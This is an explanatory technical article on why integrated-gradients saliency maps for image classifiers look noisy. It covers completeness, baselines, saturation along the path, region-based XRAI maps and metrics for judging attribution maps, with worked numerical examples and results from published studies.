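# Noise in integrated-gradients attributions and the readability of region-based saliency maps

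## What integrated gradients and region maps show

Integrated gradients (IG) explains why a neural network produced a particular output by dividing that output among the parts of the input. For a network that classifies photographs, those parts are pixels, and the result is an attribution map with one signed score per pixel, which people usually view as a picture the size of the photograph. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, which remains in wide use. IG maps tend to look grainy. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical speckle, with scores scattered over parts of the picture that look irrelevant. XRAI (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) builds on IG by adding up the scores over patches of the image and showing whole regions instead.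 A region map is easier to look at but coarser. It is hard to tell whether the grain is a flaw in the map or reflects something true about the model, partly because "noise" has several meanings.

### The number that the map explains

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

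IG explains one number at a time, so the user has to pick a class and choose between its logit and its probability. Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) use the logit, while the Keras tutorial *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* uses the softmax output. The choice can change the map, because a class's softmax probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that in a photograph with a cat and a dog, removing the dog lowers the probability of "dog" and so raises that of "cat". The dog's pixels can therefore receive scores in a map for "cat" even if the cat logit does not depend on them.

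The gradient of the chosen number with respect to a pixel value is the rate at which the number changes when only that value changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every pixel, and the earliest saliency maps were pictures of these gradients. These maps have a known weakness called saturation, which occurs when the model has enough evidence that its output flattens and a small change to even a decisive pixel has no effect.

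Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, even though the output would drop to 0 if $x$ were 0. Real classifiers behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of the network Inception V4 as a black image gradually brightens into a photograph. The score of the correct class rises early and then hardly changes.

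### The calculation

IG gets around saturation by collecting gradients along a whole path of images instead of at the last one only. The path starts at a baseline, a reference image that stands for the absence of content and is often all black, and runs in a straight line to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

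Here $x$ is the image, $x'$ the baseline, $x_i$ a single colour value and $F$ the chosen logit or probability. The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is an intermediate image. With a black baseline, it is the photograph dimmed to a fraction $\alpha$ of its brightness. The derivative measures how sensitive the output is to value $i$ at that point, and the integral averages this sensitivity over the path. The factor in front multiplies the average by the difference between value $i$ in the image and in the baseline. A value equal to its baseline therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero, so a black pixel gets zero with a black baseline, however the model uses it.

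In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

That the whole change comes back is no accident. IG has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ as $\alpha$ grows. Integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ shows that the attributions sum to the total change in output. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, as it usually is for a black image, the attributions sum to nearly the entire output.

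Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Sarpong and Commey note that any smooth path between the same two images gives the same sum, but how it is divided among pixels depends on the path. Kim and colleagues add that nobody derived the straight-line path from a guarantee that its map matches what the model uses.

In practice the calculation runs as follows.

1. Choose the class, usually the one with the highest score, and a baseline of the same size as the image.
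2. Make a series of intermediate images at even intervals between the baseline and the image.
3. Pass each one through the model and take the gradient of the class score with respect to every colour value.
4. Average the gradients for each colour value.
5. Multiply each average by the difference between image and baseline.
6. Combine the red, green and blue attributions of each pixel, normally by adding them.

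An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 separate attributions, which step 6 reduces to 89,401 by adding the channels. This preserves completeness. Many people then take the absolute value for display, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* does, which makes evidence for the class look the same as evidence against it.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise checking that the attributions roughly add up to the change in output. Recent work uses step counts within that range. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) runs IG on images with 50 steps, and Kim and colleagues use 200.

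### What a region map looks like

A region map highlights patches of an image rather than individual pixels. XRAI cuts the image into segments, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and merges them in order of their average IG attribution per pixel. The result is displayed either as a heat map of these patches or as the photograph with all but the top few per cent of its area hidden. In an example from Kapishnikov and colleagues, the top 3% of a picture of two goldfinches covers one bird and the top 10% covers both. They also compare the top 20% of a photograph of two terriers under several methods. The IG versions show scattered pixels, while XRAI picks out both dogs. The neat outlines come from the segmentation, which uses the image's colours and not the model. Sarpong and Commey describe XRAI as an aggregation layer over IG. It leaves the pixel attributions unchanged, so if they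 are wrong for an entire patch, the region map will be wrong there too.

### Three things called noise

Someone who complains that an IG map is noisy may have any of three problems in mind.

Calculation error comes from approximating the integral with a limited number of steps. In the one-variable example, five steps land on $x$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 steps it is 0.99. The usual measure of this error is the completeness gap, the absolute difference between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output. More steps shrink the gap but take longer, as *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports for IG on Earth-system models. A small gap suggests that the attributions are accurate but does not prove it, because errors of opposite sign on different pixels cancel in the sum.

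A spurious score is a non-zero attribution on a pixel whose content the model does not rely on for the given image. Adding integration steps does not remove it, because the exact integral can contain it.

Visual grain is abrupt variation of scores between neighbouring pixels. It makes a map hard to read, whether or not the scores are correct.

Any one of these can occur without the other two. For example, a toy model might add up the brightness of every second pixel, in a checkerboard pattern, and subtract the brightness of the rest. Its gradients are constant, so a single step gives the exact integral, and it relies on every pixel. For an evenly grey image and a black baseline, the map is a checkerboard of positive and negative values, which is about as grainy as a map can be, but every value is correct.

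Another example is a model that adds evidence from an object, worth 1 in this image, to evidence from the sky, worth 0.5, and caps the total at 1. Both kinds of evidence are proportional to brightness. On the path from black to the full image, they grow together and reach the cap two thirds of the way along, so exact IG gives two thirds of the credit to the object and one third to the sky. The sky's share has no calculation error, and it looks smooth if it is spread evenly over the sky's pixels. It is still spurious for this image, because blacking out the sky leaves the output at 1. The sky is back-up evidence that would count in a different image, where something hid the object.

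Calculation error alone can make a map wrong without making it noisy. If the one-variable function takes the average brightness of a uniform patch as its input, approximating the integral with five steps makes the attribution of every pixel in the patch 20% too low, so the map stays smooth.

A smoother map is therefore not necessarily more correct. Blurring the checkerboard destroys an accurate description of the model, although blurring the sky example changes little.

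### Reliance, faithfulness, precision and legibility

A model relies on a pixel or region if changing its content changes the output for this image. This definition doesn't specify the new content, but whether the output changes can depend on it. In the one-variable example, lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.5 has no effect, while lowering it to 0 removes the whole output. Any test of reliance therefore has to specify the replacement, such as black, grey, a blur or a piece of another photograph.

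Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the model relies on. Sarpong and Commey observe that researchers measure it in several ways that are not equivalent. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how well a map matches what a person would have marked.

Precision is how finely a map can locate what matters, from single pixels to whole objects. (It is unrelated to the precision that statisticians pair with recall.) An IG map scores each pixel separately, whereas a region map can be no finer than its segments. Legibility is how easily and correctly a viewer can tell which parts of the image a map marks.

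A saliency map can be easy to read and still badly unfaithful to the network. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example with images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the answer. A network reached more than 99% accuracy on these images, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network depended heavily on it. A relative of IG that averages over many baselines marks the corner. A plain edge detector draws a clear outline of the digit, which most viewers would prefer even though the detector does not use the network.

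### Automatic tests

Nobody has the correct map for a real classifier, so researchers judge maps indirectly. They either alter parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and measure how the classifier's output changes, or compare the map with an outline of the object.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) set out the deletion and insertion tests in *RISE*. In the deletion test, the tester replaces pixels with a constant value, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels replaced. If the highest-scoring pixels matter to the prediction, the probability drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. In the insertion test, the tester starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a fast rise in probability and a large area under the curve.

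The insertion test restores pixels onto a blurred canvas because a blank one would create sharp edges, and a classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring reduces that risk. The deletion test uses a different filling because blur works poorly there: a good classifier can use the surroundings to infer what a small blurred patch contained.

Kim and colleagues also subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. For IG on ImageNet images with ResNet18, they report 0.256 for insertion and 0.097 for deletion, a difference of 0.159. Their own variant, which changes the path, reaches 0.342. These figures depend on the network and on how removed pixels are filled, so they can be compared only within one set-up.

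Information curves resemble insertion but measure progress by compressed file size. Kapishnikov and colleagues start with a blurred image and sharpen it in the order given by the saliency map. At each stage they compress the image in the lossless WebP format and divide its file size by that of the compressed original. The horizontal axis shows this ratio as a proxy for the information restored. The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots the share of images that the model classifies correctly at each level. The softmax information curve (SIC) plots the class probability as a proportion of its value for the original image. A larger area under either curve is better.

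The XRAI paper argues for measuring information by file size because a few edge pixels can convey more than the same number of pixels from a patch of fur, so counting pixels would penalise maps made of connected regions. That is reasonable, but the designers of a region method chose this measure, which matters for any comparison between XRAI and IG. The curves also need a control. A random order scored an SIC area of 0.445 with ResNet50 and 0.278 with Inception, against 0.515 and 0.530 for IG with a black baseline. Public code for both XRAI and the information curves is in PAIR's *Saliency Library*.

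Localisation tests compare the map with a box or outline around the object, without altering the image. In the simplest, the pointing game, the map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box, and the result is the share of hits. Intersection over union treats the top-scoring pixels as a predicted shape and divides the area that shape shares with the outline by the total area the two cover. If the shape and outline each cover 1,000 pixels and share 500, the value is 500/1,500, or 0.33. Kapishnikov and colleagues use an outline dataset for ImageNet and report, among other measures, the F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels inside the outline with the share of the outline that is marked. People usually draw the outlines, though Kim and colleagues also use shapes from SAM 2, a segmentation model.

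*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still recommends checking maps made by random masking with insertion and deletion, together with overlap with regions that experts have defined. Insertion and deletion alter the image to test which parts the model relies on, although the altered images may be unlike any in the training data. Overlap measures how plausible the map is to a person. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a map that marks the road is right about the classifier but gets a lower overlap score.

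## Why almost every pixel receives a score

IG scores a pixel value by multiplying its difference from the baseline by its average gradient along the path, so the score is exactly zero only if one of these factors is zero. This is rare when a deep network classifies a photograph, so IG normally gives nearly every pixel a non-zero score.

### When a score is exactly zero

With a black baseline, the difference is zero for black pixels, but even a very dark red pixel gets a score through its red channel. Photographs contain few pixels in which all three colour values are 0, apart from black borders and the deepest shadows. With a grey baseline, the difference is instead zero for pixels of exactly that grey.

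The average gradient is zero if the output doesn't depend on the pixel, for example because the software crops the edges of the image before the network receives it. IG guarantees that such a pixel scores zero, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b). The average can also be zero if positive gradients on one part of the path exactly cancel negative gradients on another, but this would be unlikely in a large network.

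Even the rare score of zero is weak evidence that a model ignores a pixel, because this kind of cancellation can also give a zero to a pixel that matters. In the XRAI paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues built artificial functions of two pixels. The output is 1 when both pixels have the value 127, drops sharply if either one changes, and takes random values below about 0.5 everywhere else. Both pixels are equally important at the peak, yet for some of these functions IG gave one of them a score of zero, because the path from the baseline crosses the region of random values.

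### From a linear model to a deep network

A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, $F(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Its gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ at every point of the path, so the average is $w_i$ too, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

For a linear model with a black baseline, each pixel's score is its weight times its brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect such products to debug linear models. Ordinary training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero unless a penalty pushes it there, so a linear classifier gives a score to nearly every pixel that isn't black. These scores are all correct, because the model does rely a little on each of those pixels. Blacking out pixel $i$ lowers the output by exactly $w_i x_i$, whatever the other pixels contain.

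In a deep network, the gradient for a pixel is a sum over every route by which the pixel can influence the output. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it, or nothing if a ReLU on the route is switched off. The number of routes is enormous. In a convolutional network with 3 by 3 filters, a pixel affects up to nine positions in the next layer, up to 25 in the one after, and so on, and the last layers combine all positions into the class scores. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and mixes information between all of them in every layer. A pixel's gradient is zero only if all its routes are off or the active ones cancel exactly.

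Ordinary training does not push the gradients at irrelevant pixels towards zero. It rewards correct outputs on whole images, whereas the gradient measures how the output would change if a single input value changed slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, point out that standard training objectives do not regularise the gradients with respect to the input, and that these gradients increasingly resemble white noise as networks get deeper. Integrating along a path averages out only some of the irregularity. The rest can be small and spread over much of the image, so pixels with little or no evidence for the class still receive scores.

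In a linear model, a pixel's score equals the effect of blacking it out. This is not guaranteed in a deep network, because the gradient changes along the integration path and depends on the values of the other pixels.

### Splitting each score in two

Irregular gradients explain why scores are not zero, but not why they can be so large and contradictory even though completeness fixes their total. The geometric derivation and four-pixel example below help explain this. Both rely only on the definition of IG, and neither comes from a published paper.

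Let $d = x - x'$ be the vector of differences between image and baseline, let $\bar g$ be the average gradient along the straight path, and let $\Delta F = F(x) - F(x')$ be the total change in output. Then $\mathrm{IG}_i = d_i \bar g_i$, and completeness reads $\sum_i d_i \bar g_i = \Delta F$. Like any vector, $\bar g$ splits into a part that points along $d$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

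$$\bar g = \frac{\Delta F}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\, d + r, \qquad \sum_i d_i r_i = 0$$

Here $\lVert d\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences. Multiplying line $i$ of this equation by $d_i$ gives the attribution:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{d_i^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,\Delta F + d_i r_i$$

The first term divides the total change in output among the pixels in proportion to the squared difference between each pixel and its baseline, so these shares alone sum to $\Delta F$. The second term comes from $r$, the off-path component of the gradient, which is perpendicular to the path. The off-path terms sum to zero over the image, so completeness does not limit their size.

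If each pixel in a four-pixel image differs from the baseline by 1, then $d = (1, 1, 1, 1)$. If the average gradient is $(5, -4, 3, -3)$, the output changes by $5 - 4 + 3 - 3 = 1$.

| Pixel | Average gradient | Share of the output change | Off-path term | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.25 | −4.25 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.25 | −3.25 | −3 |
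| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The attributions sum to 1, but their absolute values total 15. Someone who looks at this map sees four strong scores of alternating sign, but the net change they explain is a fifteenth of their total magnitude. Adding the scores in pairs gives 1 for pixels 1 and 2, and 0 for pixels 3 and 4. If each pair were a patch of an image, the first patch would account for the whole output and the second for none of it, although the second patch's pixels have scores of 3 and −3.

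Opposite signs on neighbouring pixels are common in real maps. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that negative scores mostly sit right beside positive ones, as part of the same visual feature, and suggests that the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of the edge. For example, a filter that subtracts the left pixel's brightness from the right pixel's outputs 0.1 when they are 0.8 and 0.9. With a black baseline, the pixels' scores are −0.8 and 0.9.

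### Why the off-path part cannot simply go

Deleting the off-path terms seems like an easy fix, since they cause the scatter and add nothing to the total. In the four-pixel example, it would leave a score of 0.25 on every pixel.

That map would be useless as an explanation because its shares depend only on the image, the baseline and $\Delta F$. With a black baseline, it would show the photograph's squared brightness. Two classifiers whose outputs change by the same amount would get identical maps, even if they use entirely different parts of the photograph. In IG, only the off-path terms carry information about which pixels matter.

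Suppose a model uses only the first pixel and the average gradient is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, with $d$ still $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. IG correctly gives 1 to the first pixel and 0 to the rest. The even shares are again 0.25 each, so the off-path terms have to be 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. These terms move all the credit to the first pixel. Without them, the three pixels that the model never uses would each get a quarter of it.

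The split also doesn't show which part of the scatter is wrong. If the four-pixel model is linear with weights 5, −4, 3 and −3, the alternating map is correct, as it is for the checkerboard model. But a non-linear model can have the same average gradient even if replacing pixel 3 or pixel 4 doesn't change its output, and then the scores of those two pixels are spurious. The map is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires tests on the model itself.

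Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, use a related split, but they divide each small step of the path, not the gradient, into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. Moving at right angles to the gradient leaves the output unchanged, so they call that the noise direction and argue that attributions from it explain nothing. Their method discards that part of the step but keeps the whole gradient, including the component at right angles to the path, so it keeps information about individual pixels that deleting $r$ would destroy.

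### How large the off-path component is

The gradient should be compared with the directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes per unit of distance along the path. The size of this derivative equals the length of the gradient's on-path part. In the four-pixel example, the directional derivative is 0.5, while the whole gradient has length $\sqrt{59}$, or about 7.7, which is roughly 15 times as large.

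Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) made this comparison on a real network in *Guided Integrated Gradients* and found that the length of the gradient exceeded the directional derivative by an order of magnitude. From about 30% of the way along the path onward, the directional derivative was close to zero while the gradient stayed large. At a ratio of ten, the on-path component accounts for 1% of the gradient's squared length and the off-path component for the other 99%.

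The measurement comes from a single image, which is weak evidence for a general claim, though the direction of the result is hardly surprising. In a space with one dimension for each colour value in an image, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. A 299 by 299 image has 268,203 such values, so a random vector would typically be about 500 times as long as its component along the path. A ratio of ten means that the gradient is much more closely aligned with the path than a random vector would be, but is still mostly perpendicular to it.

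The Guided IG paper also compares the gradient at three points of the path with the gradients at all other steps and reports that they tend to correlate. The plotted correlations again come from one image, a photograph of a house finch. When gradients correlate, a pixel that gets a misleading value at one step tends to get similar values at others, and these add up. According to the paper, this is how pixels that do not contribute to the output end up with non-zero scores. Large off-path components would do little harm if they pointed in a new direction at each step, because averaging 200 unrelated vectors of equal length shrinks them by a factor of about 14, the square root of 200.

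The paper's explanation is based on the shape of the function that the network computes. Every point on the path is close to some images with a much higher class score and others with a much lower one. The path doesn't pass through these images, but the gradient along it still reflects the steep slopes to the sides. Guided IG, the method the paper proposes, therefore uses a different path.

A second, larger experiment in the paper used 200 ImageNet images and, for each, 50 random closed routes that start at the image, pass through two random points and return to the image. The output is the same at the start and end of each route, so the scores must sum to zero. The paper argues that each individual score should also be zero, because every closed route has a reverse that cancels it when averaged over all routes. IG's scores were not zero on any of the three networks. The mean squared error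 per colour value was between 3.8 and 6.7 times $10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.0006 to 0.0008. That is small for one value, but an image has hundreds of thousands of them. The true score of zero is a definition here, and nobody checked it by changing pixels. The experiment shows that the route affects the scores of individual pixels even when there is no change in output to explain.

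The best evidence on ordinary paths comes from *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), in which Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested three networks on 2,500 ImageNet images. They split each path where the logit had made 90% of its total change and computed attributions for the two parts separately. By completeness, the scores from the later part sum to only 10% of the total change, but their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) was larger than that of the scores from the earlier part.

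| Network | Average position of the cut, as a share of the path | Size of late scores relative to early scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 |

In terms of the split above, the output changes only a ninth as much over the late stretch as over the early one, so the late stretch's extra size has to come from off-path terms. Moving the cut to 99% of the change, which leaves almost no change for the late stretch, still gave ratios of 1.6, 1.1 and 0.8. The extra size is partly due to length, since the flat stretch takes up more than half of the path on average.

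In an example that Miglani and colleagues plot, the gradient peaks where the logit rises and then stays well above zero where the logit is almost constant. A vanished gradient therefore can't explain the flat output, which leaves the possibility that the gradient and the path point in different directions. *IG2* (2024) also interprets flat stretches this way.

The late scores are noisy but still carry some information about the model. Miglani and colleagues ranked the pixels by each set of scores, replaced the top-ranked and then the bottom-ranked pixels, and measured the area between the two resulting output curves. An area of zero would mean that replacing pixels from either end of the ranking has the same effect. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 with the early scores, 0.16 with the late ones and 0.25 with the full map. The order was the same for the other two networks. Including the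 flat stretch therefore makes the ranking worse, as one would expect if its off-path terms mix real differences between pixels with spurious ones.

### Why objects of other classes receive scores

Some scores that look misplaced arise because a softmax probability also depends on the logits of competing classes. Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability. The gradient of the probability of the target class $t$ is

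$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t(1-p_t)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} \;-\; \sum_{k \neq t} p_t\,p_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

which is a rearrangement of a formula in Miglani and colleagues. The sum on the right brings in the gradients of all the other logits, each with a minus sign.

In the XRAI paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues give probabilities for the photograph of a cat and a dog. Adding the cat to an empty image raises the probability of "cat" from near 0 to 1.0. Adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, a contribution of −0.4. If the dog class holds all of the remaining 0.4, the formula gives the cat logit's gradient a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the dog logit's gradient −0.24. At that point, the map for "cat" is as sensitive to evidence for a dog as to evidence for a cat.

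In the IG map, the scores inside the cat's bounding box summed to a positive number and those inside the dog's box to a negative one, as expected. The box totals need not be 1.0 and −0.4, because those figures come from adding one animal after the other, whereas both fade in together on IG's straight path. Completeness only requires that the whole map sum to about 0.6.

The dog's scores reflect a real effect, since removing the dog changes the probability of "cat". Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues think a softmax explanation should include this effect, because part of its purpose is to explain why the model chose this label and not another. A user who only wants the evidence for "cat" can explain the cat logit instead, which removes the competition term. The dog's pixels will usually still have non-zero scores, because the cat logit also depends on them.

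Softmax can also have the opposite effect and mute the gradients on the flat stretch of the path, because the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1. At a probability of 0.999, the factor is about 0.001. Miglani and colleagues caution that softmax helps only when the output gets that close to 1, and that it can amplify those gradients when the output settles at a lower value.

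### Non-zero scores and large scores

A map can have non-zero scores nearly everywhere even when a small share of the pixels holds most of the total attribution. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues counted how many pixels it takes to cover a given share of the total attribution magnitude (the sum of the absolute scores). Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, around 150,000 pixels per image, or 15%, held 80% of the magnitude. The average absolute score among these pixels was more than twenty times the average among the rest. The count was similar for two other attribution methods, so the long tail of small scores isn't unique to IG.

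The magnitude is even more concentrated at the very top, but in a small number of pixels. In a photograph of a fireboat, the 500 highest-scoring pixels held only 7.7% of the magnitude, though that is about 150 times what they would hold if it were spread evenly. If a display scales brightness to the largest score without clipping the highest values, roughly those 500 pixels are visible and the rest look black, even though almost all of them have scores.

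More recent networks give similar results. Myana and colleagues report the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if a single pixel has the entire score. For IG maps, it was between about 0.65 and 0.75 on six networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers. In the older pixel counts, 15% of the pixels held 80% of the magnitude, which implies a coefficient of at least about 0.65 (0.80 − 0.15). The match is only rough because Myana and colleagues computed the coefficient on maps they had prepared for display.

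Concentrated scores are not necessarily in the right place. On five of the six networks, Yang and colleagues' IDGI had the highest Gini coefficient of the methods compared, but on all six it had the lowest intersection over union with the outline of the object. Myana and colleagues conclude that IDGI concentrates its scores on a few extreme gradient irregularities. However, the overlap test sets its thresholds relative to the rescaled scores, so a map with a few very high scores marks very few pixels and does badly regardless of where they are.

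## Finding the source of the noise in a given map

The noise in an IG map can come from the numerical calculation, the baseline, the part of the path where the output is flat, or the network's own gradients. It makes sense to check them in this order because the early checks are quick and any error they uncover would distort the later ones. These checks can locate the source of the noise, but they rarely show whether a score is spurious. Determining that requires changing the image and measuring the output.

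### Check the calculation

The first check is to add up the signed attributions, before taking absolute values or clipping for display, and compare the sum with the change in output. If the two differ noticeably, the map needs to be recomputed with more integration steps and checked again.

Suppose a classifier's logit is 0.4 for a black image and 12.4 for the photograph, so the attributions should sum to 12. If 25 steps give a sum of 10.5, the completeness gap is 1.5, or 12.5% of the change. If 100 steps give 11.7, the gap is 0.3, or 2.5%, within the 5% margin that Sundararajan and colleagues use.

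There is no agreed threshold for the gap. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing it with the size of the output and uses 500 steps in its examples. Comparing the gap with the change in output is safer when the baseline also has a high output. If the logit is 11 for the baseline and 12 for the photograph, a gap of 0.5 is only 4% of the output but half of the change, which is what the attributions should sum to.

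A large gap proves that the calculation is inaccurate, but a small one can hide pixel errors that cancel. A function of two pixels shows how badly this can go wrong:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

The first pixel affects the output only below 1 and the second only above 1. When both rise from 0 to 2, each adds exactly 1 to the output, so both should score 1. Taking the gradient at the end of each step gives these results:

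| Steps | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 2 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The gap is zero even with a single step, which gives all the credit to one pixel.

Comparing two maps pixel by pixel, for example one with 200 steps and one with 400, is therefore useful. If the specks keep their places and values, calculation error is an unlikely cause. Doubling the number of evenly spaced steps reuses all the old points, so shifting the points by half a step makes the comparison stricter. Convergence only means that the map is close to the exact integral for the chosen baseline and path.

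### Change the baseline

Each score contains the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so the baseline can leave a pattern of its own in the map. One can find this pattern by recomputing the map with several baselines and keeping everything else the same.

With a constant-colour baseline, pixels near that colour get scores near zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bright value of 0.9 differs from black by 0.9 and from white by −0.1. If the average gradient were the same on both paths, the black baseline would give this pixel a score nine times as large as the white baseline would, with the opposite sign. A dark pixel would show the reverse. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the map. XRAI combines a black and a white baseline.

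Checking the baseline's actual colour can also help. Many models receive normalised colour values, for which zero is not black. Miglani and colleagues use a baseline of zeros, which appears grey in their illustration.

A baseline could instead take whichever extreme, 0 or 1, is farther from each colour value. Every value then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, so none gets zero attribution just because it matches the baseline. But this baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it no longer represents missing content.

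When the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, integrated gradients compares each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. In a clear sky the two are almost equal, so the scores are close to zero, while pixels at edges and in fine textures stand out. Someone who sees only this map could conclude that the model relies on edges, even though the baseline has suppressed the scores in smooth areas.

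A baseline of random noise can create grain by itself. Suppose a linear model gives the same weight $w$ to every pixel in an evenly lit patch with a brightness of 0.9. If the baseline values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the scores have a mean of $0.4w$ and a standard deviation of about $0.29w$. The map is speckled even though the pixels are identical and the model weights them equally. The specks appear in different places with a new random baseline, which makes this source easy to recognise. Averaging the maps from 100 noise baselines would reduce the standard deviation to about $0.03w$.

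The baselines to average over can also come from the training photographs. Expected gradients draws a random baseline and a random position on the path for each sample, then averages the results. It needs more samples than IG to converge, so the completeness check becomes more important. The attributions should sum to the model's output for the photograph minus its average output for the baselines.

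Averaging over baselines removes the random specks but may leave the blind spot. In a linear model the averaged score is $w_i(x_i - m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the mean of the baseline values, so a pixel at that mean still scores zero. The mean is mid-grey for uniform noise, or for black and white baselines in equal parts. In a deep network the gradient varies from one baseline to another, so the averaged score of such a pixel may not be zero.

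None of this identifies the correct baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used different baselines to rank the pixels in 1,000 correctly classified images, then replaced the top-ranked pixels. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most alternatives as baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a baseline does better when it resembles the replacement. The article doesn't name a best baseline. A score that changes greatly between baselines depends heavily on that choice, but each map is still correct relative to its own baseline.

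The baseline's effect also depends on the network, so a baseline that works well on one model may work badly on another. Myana and colleagues tested twelve baselines with their method ERIG, which weights squared gradients and omits the factor for the difference between pixel and baseline, so the baseline can affect the result only through the path. Constant colours all gave similar overlap with the object's outline. Replacing a black baseline with Gaussian noise cut the intersection over union from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, a vision transformer, but only from 0.162 to 0.158 on ResNet101.

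### Plot the output along the path

The next possible source of noise is saturation, where the output hardly changes along part of the path but the scores keep accumulating. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient against position on the path. This takes almost no extra computation, since IG already passes every intermediate image through the model.

You can measure the effect by splitting the path where the output has made 90% of its total change and displaying the attributions from the two parts as separate maps. If the late map is larger in magnitude than the early one and looks like the full map, the flat stretch after the split dominates the result.

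This is common in older convolutional networks. Miglani and colleagues compared the sizes of the two parts. They also compared the parts' patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps at right angles. The table shows the averages.

| Network | Early and late scores | Early scores and full map | Late scores and full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
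| ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

On all three networks, the full map resembles the late scores more than the early ones. *Integrated Decision Gradients* also distinguishes the stretch where the model reaches its decision from the saturated stretch. In the 2023 paper's illustration, the gradient 2% of the way along the path shows the object clearly, though this is a visual judgement about one image.

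Myana and colleagues plot the path in more detail, averaging over 100 ImageNet images with 200 steps each. The output is flat at first, then changes quickly, then plateaus. A single cut at 90% therefore puts both the flat beginning and the rise in the early map. When the plot has this shape, three maps are more informative than two.

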